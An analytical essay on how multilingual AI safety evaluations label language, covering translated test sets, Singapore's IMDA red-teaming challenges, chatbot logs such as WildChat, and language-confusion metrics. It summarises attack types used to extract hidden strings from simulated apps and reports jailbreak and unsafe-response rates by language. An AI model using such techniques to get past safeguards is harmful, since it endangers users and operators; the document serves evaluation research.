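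Some perfectly translated prompts still had large gaps, with extreme τ values. Native speakers examined 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or racial slurs, and in five the request seemed less threatening or had a different tone in the other language. The English originals had faults too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

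*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) argues that translation quality is unlikely to explain the language differences it found. One reason it gives is that the best and worst languages differed by only 0.06 on an automatic quality scale, much less than on its measure of safety costs. This is weak evidence because the two scales have different units and a good average can hide a few severe errors. The paper's other checks are more persuasive. Native speakers rated 50 prompts in each language and found that the meaning survived, and judging the responses after translating them back barely changed the results on average.

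Researchers can also repeat their analysis using only the translations that pass a strict check. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) does this for Igbo and Swahili requests. It keeps only translations that two language models accept and a third rates as preserving both the meaning and the harmful intent. The third model rated harmful intent as preserved in 93.6% to 100% of the translations, depending on the language.

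*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares two machine translations of each prompt and drops the prompts on which they differ too much. There were no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English and 35 to 375 prompts in five other languages, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Dropping the prompts changed the rates for individual languages by at most 2.4 points. Translation noise of that size could not explain the whole gap unless both translation programs had made the same mistakes. It could affect the order of the five languages, which had only five to eight unsafe responses each. The highest rate on any part of the test, 24% in Yoruba, comes from six unsafe responses that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

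### What a fixed label controls for

Translated prompts, like prompts with broad labels such as "Arabic", provide stronger evidence for comparing two models than for comparing two languages, although one model may cope better with faulty translations. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that without translation errors, models would score higher on translated accuracy tests, but their ranking would barely change. A safety ranking could be less stable, since a model that understands a bad translation better may also give more harmful detail.

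Even when the language labels are fixed, which model has the larger gap between languages can depend on whether researchers measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. Suppose model X responds unsafely to 2% of prompts in English and 8% in Hindi, and model Y to 20% and 30%. Model Y has the larger gap in percentage points (10 against 6), but model X has the larger ratio (4 against 1.5). When the English rate is zero, as in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the ratio is undefined.

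Averaging over models can also mislead, because one very unsafe model can raise the average for a language. *Lumen-bench* (2026) avoids this by comparing each of 30 models with itself on identical scenarios. With one set of instructions, 14 models broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often and 12 showed no difference. The results for Portuguese were similar (14, 5 and 11), but the gap did not appear with every set of instructions or in every check.

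The *Lumen-bench* scenarios were originally in Portuguese, so bad translation into Portuguese cannot explain that result. But English is one of the languages they were translated into, and translation errors in the English version could still affect the comparison.

Prompts written by native speakers might reveal more than translated ones. The Canadian team translated its prompts into formal Farsi, although people often chat in a substantially different, informal style. *TukaBench* found that prompts adapted to local culture exposed more safety failures than direct translations. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, combined translated prompts with other sources in a set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. But Zhang and colleagues point out that its native prompts have no matching versions in the other languages. A difference in results between languages could therefore come from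 the requests themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm. It also advises checking automatic judges separately in each language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* recommends recording the language of each part of a prompt and how much of the text is translated. Readers could then tell whether a "Farsi" result came from prompts entirely in Farsi or from prompts with English names and terms.

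Translated test sets fix the language of each prompt in advance. If the translations preserve the requests and every language gets the same set, a gap between languages can't be due to differences in topic or to label errors that depend on the response. It could still be due to the language, the translation, the model's comprehension or the judge, and speakers of the language might not see the same gap with their own prompts.

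## Human red teaming in English and regional languages

Red teamers write their own prompts, whereas translated test sets can only include requests that someone first thought of in the original language. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in November 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 69.4% of the successful attempts used regional-language prompts. IMDA counts every tested language except English as regional, including Mandarin. The trade publication Campaign Asia reported the figure under the headline *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*.

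### Language assigned by task

The exercise brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Each delegation had five testers and one annotator, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, so about 45 people wrote the prompts. They looked for stereotyped answers, such as one that links an ethnic group with crime, and were told to write as ordinary users would.

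The four models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country tested three of them under codenames.

The first task was in English, and testers had to refer to their own culture through names, holidays or other local details. The second task used one regional language per country: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, or Malay for both Malaysia and Singapore. Each task lasted two hours. The language label came from the task and the tester's country, so a language identifier could not mislabel a romanised Hindi prompt as English.

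However, the second task also used English. Testers were instructed to type "the same prompt in English and separately in your native language" on a split screen. A prompt that produced a biased answer only in the native language counted as a success. IMDA does not say whether the platform saved the English half, whether a biased answer in English alone could count, or how annotators treated pairs where both answers were biased. IMDA counts everything from the second task as regional-language data.

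If some of those submissions were actually in English, the two main results would change in opposite directions. Suppose 138 of the 1,380 submissions in the second task were in English and annotators accepted them at the same rate as submissions in the first task. Moving them to the English group would raise the regional acceptance rate from 67.2% to 69.2%, but lower the regional share of successful attempts from 69.4% to 64.3%.

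The report gives no count of mixed-language prompts and no rule for them, so it is unclear whether a prompt that was half English and half Malay was acceptable in either task. In one example from Japan, marked as an English prompt, the tester asks for a pitch that will persuade "my senpais", using a Japanese word for senior colleagues. Testers who draw on their own culture will naturally write prompts like this.

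### Recomputing the headline

Testers flagged and submitted answers they thought were biased. An annotator then accepted or rejected each submission, and IMDA calls the accepted ones "successful exploits".

| | English task | Regional-language task |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged submissions | 829 | 1,380 |
| Accepted | 408 | 927 |
| Rejected | 408 | 449 |
| Disputed | 13 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 49.2% | 67.2% |
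| Share of all submissions | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Share of all successful exploits | 30.6% | 69.4% |

Much of the regional languages' 69.4% share of exploits reflects the larger number of submissions in those languages. Regional languages produced 2.27 times as many exploits as English because testers submitted 1.66 times as many answers and annotators accepted them at 1.36 times the rate. If annotators had accepted the same proportion in both tasks, the regional-language share would still have been 62.5%. If the organisers had allowed four hours for the second task, the share would probably have been higher with the same models.

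The acceptance rates are a better comparison because they don't depend directly on how many answers the testers submitted. The overall gap is 18 percentage points, and there is a gap in all five categories of bias, ranging from 8 points for race, religion and ethnicity to 33 points for biases specific to one country. A different mix of categories does not explain the overall gap. If annotators had accepted regional-language submissions at the English rate for each category, they would have accepted 49.0% of them.

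The gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points if all the submissions were independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because only a few dozen people wrote the prompts. An online round in December 2024 produced 1,887 exploits from 3,104 submissions, but the report does not split those figures by language.

### Why neither figure is a rate per prompt

Testers submitted only the answers they considered biased, and the report does not give the number of other prompts they tried. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often annotators agreed with the testers, not how often the models gave biased answers. At one point, IMDA says that 55.6% of "all prompts" on race, religion and ethnicity led to an exploit in English, but this figure is 115 out of 207 flagged submissions.

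In a hypothetical example, a tester tries 100 prompts in English and 100 in Malay, and the model gives 20 biased answers in each language. The tester flags 40 English answers and 30 Malay ones, including all the biased answers. If the annotators judge correctly, they accept 50% of the flagged English answers and 67% of the flagged Malay ones. These acceptance rates are close to the real figures, even though the model in the example is equally biased in both languages.

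Comparing success rates requires the number of attempts as well as the number of exploits. Testers succeeded 2.27 times as often per prompt in regional languages if they tried the same number of prompts in both tasks, but equally often if they tried 2.27 times as many regional prompts. To try that many, they would have had to work much faster in the second task, but the instructions allowed them to reuse prompts from the first. They could also have chosen prompts that had already worked, which would raise the regional acceptance rate.

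Some testers' impressions differed from the acceptance rates. IMDA says that models did significantly worse in regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. It lists Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries with relatively high regional success rates. But according to the University of Tokyo, the delegations from those three countries and India found it easier to get harmful answers in English. IMDA's earlier blog post, *Stress-testing AI*, also says that English was easier for some countries.

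Both could be right. A tester might need more attempts to get a biased answer in Malay but be more certain when one appears. Acceptance rates by country would help test this, but the report's table, though captioned as a breakdown by country, gives results by type of bias.

### Differences between annotators

IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while one annotator from each country graded the regional-language ones. The local annotators may have recognised stereotypes that the staff would have missed. They may also have been more lenient, since they were grading their own delegation in a competition with team prizes.

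Grading standards would have to differ greatly between the two tasks to explain the whole gap. If 49.2% of submissions deserved acceptance in both tasks, the regional annotators would have had to accept about 35% of those they should have rejected. A smaller difference could still explain part of the gap. IMDA says that more than one annotator per regional language would have helped, and it cites the variation in success rates between countries and languages as a sign of how subjective the grading was. That subjectivity makes the success rates weaker evidence about the models.

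IMDA also acknowledges that testers' language skills affected the results and that the models received different prompts, so the exercise cannot rank the models fairly. Some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and a model may have picked whichever group came first. Repeating those prompts with the groups in reverse order would show whether it did.

These problems matter less if the aim is to find many kinds of failure. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written by people involved in organising the exercise, describes this as the main goal of red teaming. The scoring encouraged it by giving bonus points for unusual exploits and for covering several types of bias. It also gave three points for an exploit that took one prompt but only one point for an exploit that took three, which probably helps explain another widely reported result, that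 86.1% of exploits needed just one prompt.

### Answers that mixed languages

The models sometimes answered in the wrong language or mixed several languages. The Thai delegation complained of gibberish in Russian and other languages. IMDA does not report how often such answers occurred, but its examples include some.

In a Mandarin example, a tester asked a model to complete sentences about the characters of a rich man and a poor man. The model described the rich man as arrogant, inserted "وزن", a word in Arabic script meaning "weight", and continued in Chinese. The machine translation printed beside the answer omits the word, so someone reading only the English would not know that the answer mixed languages. In a Hindi example, the model wrote the first letter of "Raja" in Devanagari and the rest in Latin letters, but the translation shows an ordinary English spelling.

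The stray word does not change the stereotype in the Mandarin answer, but a label based on the task would miss it.

### The 2026 challenge

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, with more than 80 experts from 14 countries. This time, the testers tried to make simulated apps reveal hidden strings of text. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), each tester had seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. The organisers machine-translated the tasks, and partner institutes in each country reviewed the translations.

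The language label still depended on the part of the exercise and the tester's country, although it now also described the app. It could differ from the language of the prompt. For example, Vietnamese testers tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay, with less success than on the Vietnamese apps. The report does not state which language these attempts counted towards. It recommends that developers test mixed-language prompts, but gives no separate results for them.

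Reporting separate results for each language format would be practical. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes another test, in which testers of a Thai bank's internal chatbot used four formats: Thai, romanised Thai, English and mixed English-Thai.

The 2026 challenge improved the measure of success. Testers succeeded by finding the hidden string, so no annotator had to judge the answer. IMDA also calculated success rates from all attempts, not just those that testers chose to submit.

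| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent of a request through language or phrasing | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting how the app splits up text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using social or cultural cues | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

GovInsider reports that the apps were "far more secure" in English. That fits the second row, but the last row shows almost no difference, and attacks using social or cultural cues worked more often in English.

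The regional figures are also averages over countries. If one team succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts and another in 9 of 10, the average of their rates would be 50%, although only 17% of all attempts succeeded. The report does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot recalculate the rates.

The report's most striking language comparison comes from one tester, who reportedly extracted the hidden text in one attempt in Khmer but needed 58 in English, using the same question in both languages. An earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), gives different questions for the two languages and counts 58 techniques, not 58 attempts. In the later report, the same Khmer question also failed once and succeeded once when only the hidden text had changed, so a single quick success is weak evidence of a difference between languages.

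### What local testers add

Local testers can find problems that a translated test would miss. In 2024, Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting meaning for a Thai idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. This prompt has no English original to translate. Indian testers asked about caste, and Korean testers asked about Korean beauty standards. By contrast, Hu and colleagues built their Singapore test from existing collections of hate speech.

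People can also vary how formal their language is. In 2026, Singaporean testers found that they could extract the hidden text more easily with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. A single "Malay" label would hide this difference, and a test using only formal translations would underestimate the risk for people who write informally.

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared 500 translated prompts in each of four languages with versions adapted to local culture, to measure how much local content changes the results. In Korean, for example, a request to insult Black people in New York became a request to insult people from the Gyeongsang region. The table shows the unsafe-response rates, averaged over four small open-weight models.

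| Language | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% |

In this test, adapting the prompts to local contexts instead of only translating them raised the rate of unsafe responses by 9.3 percentage points on average. Translation made the models look safer, but the languages ranked in the same order either way. The effect varied by topic, and for Korean prompts about false information, the rate was 15.5 points lower with the adapted prompts than with the translations.

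A language model wrote the adapted prompts and experts reviewed them, so the study does not show what local people would have found by writing their own prompts. Adapting a request to a local setting can also change how harmful it is.

To compare languages using prompts from local testers, researchers would need to run each prompt in both languages and keep both answers, including the harmless ones. The split-screen task in 2024 came close to this design. With complete pairs of answers, IMDA could have counted how many prompts produced bias only in English and how many only in the regional language, as the Korean team did for jailbreaks in the ten-language joint exercise. The same annotators would also need to grade both answers. Researchers would still have to report prompts that depend on an idiom or a local expression separately, because these have no exact English equivalent.

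## Conversation logs from deployed systems

Conversation logs are the most direct record of what people ask chatbots and how they phrase it. Unlike red teamers and translators, who know which language a study requires, users choose their own language and may mix it with another or switch partway through a conversation. The logs are usually too big for people to label, so software assigns the language labels.

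### How two public collections label language

For WildChat, researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The enlarged version, WildChat-4.8M, has 3.2 million conversations in its public release and runs to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website in 2023.

In WildChat-4.8M, a language identifier labels every user and model message. The conversation is then labelled with the language detected in the most messages, according to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*. The model's messages therefore count as much as the user's, and a one-word "thanks" counts as much as a page. If a user sends two prompts in Hindi and one in English, and the model answers all three in English, the conversation is labelled English by four messages to two, although most of the prompts were in Hindi.

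A conversation with one prompt and one response is tied whenever the two are in different languages. The card doesn't state how ties are settled. Ties could matter because short conversations are common. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed a sample of 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations, 63% of which had a single prompt.

Model responses can also make a conversation's language harder to identify. *OLA* (2026) found stray Chinese or Cyrillic text in responses to prompts that mixed Korean and English. A stray word would rarely change the label of a long response, but an answer mainly in an unexpected language could change the label of a short conversation.

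In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a program called Polyglot assigned a language tag to each conversation. The paper's description of the tags doesn't specify which text the program processed. The average prompt is 69.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the average response 214.5, so models wrote about three quarters of the text. If Polyglot processed whole conversations, the tags would mostly reflect the language of the responses. Researchers who want a label for each prompt have to run a language identifier themselves.

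Neither the WildChat card nor that description gives an error rate for the labels. Polyglot found 154 languages in a million conversations, while earlier releases of WildChat had 68. Some conversations labelled with the rarest of the 154 languages could actually be in English, though the two services may also have attracted different users.

### Studies that start from the English tag

Many researchers use these collections to study only English conversations. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures that users don't complain about, such as a wrong answer that the user accepts. They began with the 478,498 English conversations among WildChat's 1,039,785, and they describe no separate language check. While reading WildChat transcripts by hand, they came across users who switched between languages.

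Label errors would probably have little effect on their main result. A language model classified 62.6% of the sampled conversations as containing some kind of failure. If 2% of the sample were really in other languages, the failure rate among the English conversations would differ from 62.6% by at most 1.3 percentage points, however often the mislabelled conversations failed.

The larger effect is on what the sample leaves out. Selecting only conversations labelled English excluded 54% of WildChat, including any mixed-language conversations labelled as another language. Potts and Sudhof then removed conversations that consisted only of an immediate refusal and those marked as adversarial or explicit in WildChat's metadata. These choices were sensible for studying everyday failures, but the remaining conversations can't be used to compare refusal rates between English and another language.

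*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) selected conversations that contained Python code and were "machine-tagged as English", and it identified the tag as WildChat's conversation-level field. This left 11,429 conversations with 40,331 user messages. Python's keywords are English words, so a language identifier could label a message as English because of its code. Some of these users may therefore have written their questions in another language.

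### Safety outcomes in logs

To compare safety across languages, a researcher would combine the language labels with a second set of automatic labels for harmful content. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* used OpenAI's moderation tool to label harmful content. It counted a conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak attempt, and one with a flagged model response as a success. By this measure, Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, had 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes, while Llama-2-13B-chat, from the same year, had 831 attempts and 53 successes.

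Splitting these counts by language would add the moderation tool's errors to Polyglot's. The moderation tool misses some harmful text even after updates. It had an F1 score of only 0.36 on a small set made up mostly of toxic messages that its previous version had missed. If it missed more harmful responses in Hindi than in English, models would look safer in Hindi.

A conversation counts as unsafe if the tool flags any message in it, so longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. If each exchange had a 2% chance of a flag, about 4% of two-exchange conversations would count as unsafe, compared with almost 10% of five-exchange ones. Two languages could therefore have different unsafe rates simply because their speakers had conversations of different lengths.

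Filtering before publication can also create a gap in toxicity rates between languages, even when every language label is correct. The public release of WildChat-4.8M leaves out 1,543,476 conversations, about a third of the total, because automatic tools flagged them as toxic. Researchers must apply for access to the full version. Suppose a log has 1,000 English and 1,000 Swahili conversations, and 200 in each language are toxic. If the tools catch 90% of the toxic English conversations but only half of the toxic Swahili ones, 2.4% of the remaining English conversations and 11.1% of the remaining Swahili ones are toxic.

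Refusals can also affect the labels by changing the length of a conversation. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people stop writing after a refusal, using English conversations from both collections. The same model sometimes refused a prompt in one conversation and answered a nearly identical prompt in another, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation pool with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

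If a user leaves right after a refusal in English, WildChat's labelling rule could produce a tie between English and the user's language. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations that open in Hindi, 200 contain a refusal in English and the rest are entirely in Hindi. Half of the refused users leave at once, and the others send another Hindi prompt and get a Hindi answer. If ties count as English, 100 of the refusals move to the English group, and the measured Hindi refusal rate is 11.1% instead of 20%. If the refusal drives away another 20 of the 200 refused users, the rate falls to 9.1%. The tie rule therefore causes most of the error, and the additional departures add about two percentage points. Kireyev's results are for English, so the effect could be larger or smaller among Hindi speakers.

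The refusal labels are uncertain even in English. Kireyev's two automatic judges agreed on 89% of the first responses that both of them labelled.

### Values that Claude expresses in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares many more languages, though it measures values and not safety failures. It covers 309,815 conversations with the chatbot Claude, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

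In every conversation, the user asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each conversation and marked whether each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, was present in the responses. Anthropic then used the values that tended to appear together to reduce the set to four axes, each running between two groups of values. A conversation with many signs of warmth and few of rigour falls towards the warm end of one axis. The comparison controls for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

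| Axis | Languages towards the first end | Languages towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often used polite language and humour and praised people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi could end up thinking better of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

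These are differences in average tone, and the four axes together capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. The differences are also little help in judging how Claude handles harmful requests. "Caution" on this scale includes values such as harm reduction, but a response can express caution and still contain dangerous instructions, and a deferential response about a job offer is not unsafe. The finding that Claude is most cautious in English therefore does not show that it gives fewer unsafe responses in English.

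Anthropic's article doesn't explain how each conversation got its language label or what happened to mixed and romanised conversations. It refers readers to a separate appendix for the details of the method. Those details matter because labelling errors could easily affect a language's average more than chance does. With roughly 15,500 conversations per language, and assuming that they are independent, chance would rarely move an average by more than 0.02 standard deviations, while the largest average that the article gives for a model is 0.24.

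Drawing equal numbers from each language does not make the labels more precise. A third of the messages labelled Swahili in the constructed log were English, so a sample of 5,000 of them would contain about 1,700 English messages. The 20 most common languages on Claude.ai are presumably less rare than Swahili was in that log, so their labels are probably more precise. If these errors were unrelated to Claude's tone, they would make its tone in other languages look closer to its tone in English than it is.

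Romanised text could have the opposite effect. Suppose that Claude's average warmth is 0.3 in conversations in Devanagari, 0 in romanised Hindi and −0.1 in English, and that half of Hindi conversations are in each script. The true average for Hindi is 0.15, which is 0.25 above English. If the identifier labels all the romanised conversations English, the Hindi average rises to 0.3. The English average doesn't change much, because there are too few romanised conversations, so the gap grows to about 0.4. Controlling for task and topic would not remove this error.

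Claude's value labels may be biased too, for example if polite forms of address in Hindi make a response seem warmer than its English equivalent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested for this by reviewing labels by hand and translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The translation test cannot reveal errors in the language labels, because the language of each translation is already known.

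### How people mix languages with chatbots

The damage from giving each conversation one language label depends on how people use their languages. Bush and colleagues observed language use directly among 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about university and the second about local food and culture. They could use Dutch, English, Spanish, the local creole or any other language.

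Only 13 of the students' 479 messages mixed languages, but between 28% and 67% of the students, depending on the topic and the chatbot, switched languages between messages at least once. Under WildChat's rule, a harmful request in English could then be counted as Papiamentu.

The average share of a student's messages in the creole or Spanish also differed by topic, rising from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the one about culture. The increase was clear among students who talked to GPT-5.5 (3% to 22%), but there was almost none among those who talked to Llama 4 Maverick. Over the whole sample, it could have been due to chance. The culture conversation always came second, so some students may simply have become more relaxed about using other languages. In a comparison group of 20 international students, English similarly fell from 99% of messages to 87%.

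If this holds in ordinary use, a chatbot's log would contain a lot of English about coursework and a lot of Papiamentu about food and family. Topic would then confound a comparison of refusal rates between the two languages, even when the same people wrote both sets of messages.

The students' choice of language also depended on the chatbot. It opened every conversation in English, and two thirds of the students said they preferred English with AI, although 83% preferred Papiamentu with friends. Bush and colleagues suggest that students may have expected the chatbot to be poor at Papiamentu. In one exchange, a student wrote in English, the chatbot replied in Dutch and the student continued in Dutch. Language labels based only on the prompts are therefore not fully independent of the model's behaviour, because earlier responses may influence every prompt after the first.

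*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) tested a bot that mixed Spanish and English while completing a map task with people. Participants generally enjoyed this when the mixing was predictable. When it was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and completed it less successfully. People who have had such experiences may avoid mixing languages with chatbots, so logs may contain less mixing than their conversations with friends.

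The low rate of mixing in Curaçao and Aruba may not hold elsewhere. There were few students, their messages were short, and the chatbot had instructions to reply entirely in the language of the latest message. Hinglish speakers, many of whom mix languages within a sentence, could produce a very different log.

### Label checks for a log study

Researchers can test in an experiment whether a model treats the same request differently in two languages, but they need logs to learn how often people make that request, how they spell it, and what they do after a refusal. The two methods can be combined. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 single-prompt conversations in their WildChat sample, and found far fewer failures than in the original responses. They used only English conversations. For a multilingual version, researchers could start with real prompts that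 speakers had labelled by hand and translate each one into the other languages. The request would then be the same in every language, and the original prompt would keep the user's wording.

For a study that compares languages in an existing log, a reader should look for the following:

- whether the label describes the prompt, the response or the whole conversation, and what happens to ties
- which identifier produced it, and whether that program recognises romanised text
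- the label precision for each language, from a random sample read by speakers, with refusals and other responses sampled separately
- how many conversations were mixed or uncertain, and which group they went into
- what the data set's publishers had already filtered out
- whether the gap between languages remains under a second labelling rule

A random sample will rarely include messages in a small language that the identifier has labelled English, but WildChat's metadata can help find them. The dataset records each user's country and the languages their browser accepts, so a Hindi speaker could read messages labelled English that came from browsers set to Hindi. These would probably contain much more romanised Hindi than a random sample. The search would still miss Hindi speakers who keep their browser in English, so it could provide examples of these errors but not measure how common they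 are in the whole log.

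## Measuring the language of the response

A model given a Hindi prompt may answer in English, begin in Hindi and switch partway, or write text that makes no sense in any language. The prompt's label is the same in each case, so researchers need a separate label for the response.

The language a model writes in can also affect how safe its answer is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested this with models that could fetch web pages. Each model received a harmful request in English, a link to a page in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili that directly assisted with the request, and an instruction to answer in either English or the page's language. Four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when told to answer in English and 57.4% when told to use the page's language. The rise was 12.3 percentage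 points for Chinese and Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Just over half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals under the English instruction.

A model that often drifts into English may therefore look safer in its results for Hindi prompts than it is when it writes Hindi. Drift was common among the smaller models in the same study. When the page was in English and the models could choose which language to answer in, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered in English 54.5% of the time for requests in Chinese or Hindi, and 71.0% of the time for requests in Igbo or Swahili. The commercial models did so 5.8% and 21.7% of the time. The English page probably encouraged English answers, so there might be less drift in ordinary chat.

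### Pass rates for lines and words

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, use the term "language confusion" for text that a model writes in a language the user did not want. Their benchmark covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 prompts that call for an answer in the prompt's own language, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. They check each response in two stages:

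1. They split the response into lines and run fastText on every line of more than four words. The response passes if every line is in the expected language.
2. They search the responses that passed for stray words. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, they look for English words from a dictionary list, without the capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms. In languages with Latin letters, they look for characters from outside the language's script.

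If N is the number of responses, E_L the number that fail the first check and E_W the number that fail the second, then

line-level pass rate = (N − E_L) / N

word-level pass rate = (N − E_L − E_W) / (N − E_L)

The word-level pass rate can be misleading on its own because it covers only responses that pass the line-level check. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English and one entirely in Arabic. Its line-level pass rate is 1%, but its word-level pass rate, calculated from the one Arabic response, is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 2% here.

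The second check can miss words from another language that uses the same alphabet. An English word in a Spanish answer passes because all its letters are valid in Spanish. A short English refusal to a Spanish prompt, such as "I cannot help", would pass both checks because it has too few words for fastText. In the six languages with other scripts, the second check detects only English words. The stray Arabic-script word in the Mandarin answer from Singapore's red-teaming exercise would probably have passed both checks.

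The method also needs one expected language for each response, so it would count a natural Hinglish answer to a Hinglish prompt as an error. Marchisio and colleagues did not test mixed-language prompts, and they limited responses to 100 tokens, so they could not detect a switch to another language after that point.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 70B passed the line check on 46.0% of the prompts that required an answer in the prompt's own language, and on none of the Korean ones. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed on 99.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. When the prompt was in English and the answer had to be in another language, GPT-4o passed on 92.4%. The best model, at 95.4%, was a version of Command R+ from Cohere, the researchers' own company.

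Training in English seems to have caused much of the problem. Llama 3 70B had an average line-level pass rate of 94.7% across six languages before instruction training and 12.1% after it. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Command R on only English instructions, its pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the training data was in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

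Later papers use these measures in different ways. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) keeps the line-level pass rate. *TLPO* (2026) uses the name "word pass rate" for the share of words written entirely in the expected script. A 100-word response with one stray Chinese word scores 99% on that measure but fails under the original definition. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses. *UrduBench* (2026) accepts an answer only if Urdu is the sole language detected, but leaves out very short responses, which in a safety test would include many refusals.

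### Stray characters in newer models

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did not use the 2024 benchmark because some of its prompts call for natural mixing of languages and its language detector makes mistakes. Instead, they asked models to translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They chose sentences whose human translations contain no Latin letters, and counted the responses that contained at least one character from an unintended script. The table gives the results for six models from 2025.

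| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok-4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These rates are low, but translation is an easy test because the prompt names the language to write in. Some of the Latin letters may also have been acceptable, for example in a name that the human translator had converted to the local script. In a second set of sentences, where Latin letters could be appropriate, 38% of the human translations contained some.

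### Detecting switches between Chinese and English

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches in the reasoning that models write before a final answer. They gave the models 500 mathematics problems in both Chinese and English. Their detector first removes formulas, digits, brackets and Greek letters. It then finds runs of Chinese characters and runs of unaccented Latin letters, and records a switch wherever one kind of run follows the other.

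Some Latin letters in a Chinese solution are mathematical notation rather than English, so the detector ignores single letters, which are usually variables, and function names such as "sin" and "cos". It also ignores strings of two or three capitals, which usually name parts of a geometric figure. Without these exclusions, an ordinary Chinese geometry solution would seem to switch language repeatedly.

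A safety test would need different exclusions. Under the rule about capitals, the detector would ignore "DNA" in a Chinese answer, but it would count the name of a drug or computer program in Latin letters as a switch to English. It would also treat a French sentence as English.

QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, switched languages at least once in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese problems, but only 4.3% of its tokens were not in Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 27.1% and 0.4%. A pass-or-fail measure that rejects any response with a switch would therefore reject more than three quarters of QwQ's responses. Many of the switches were short technical terms, such as "polynomial long division".

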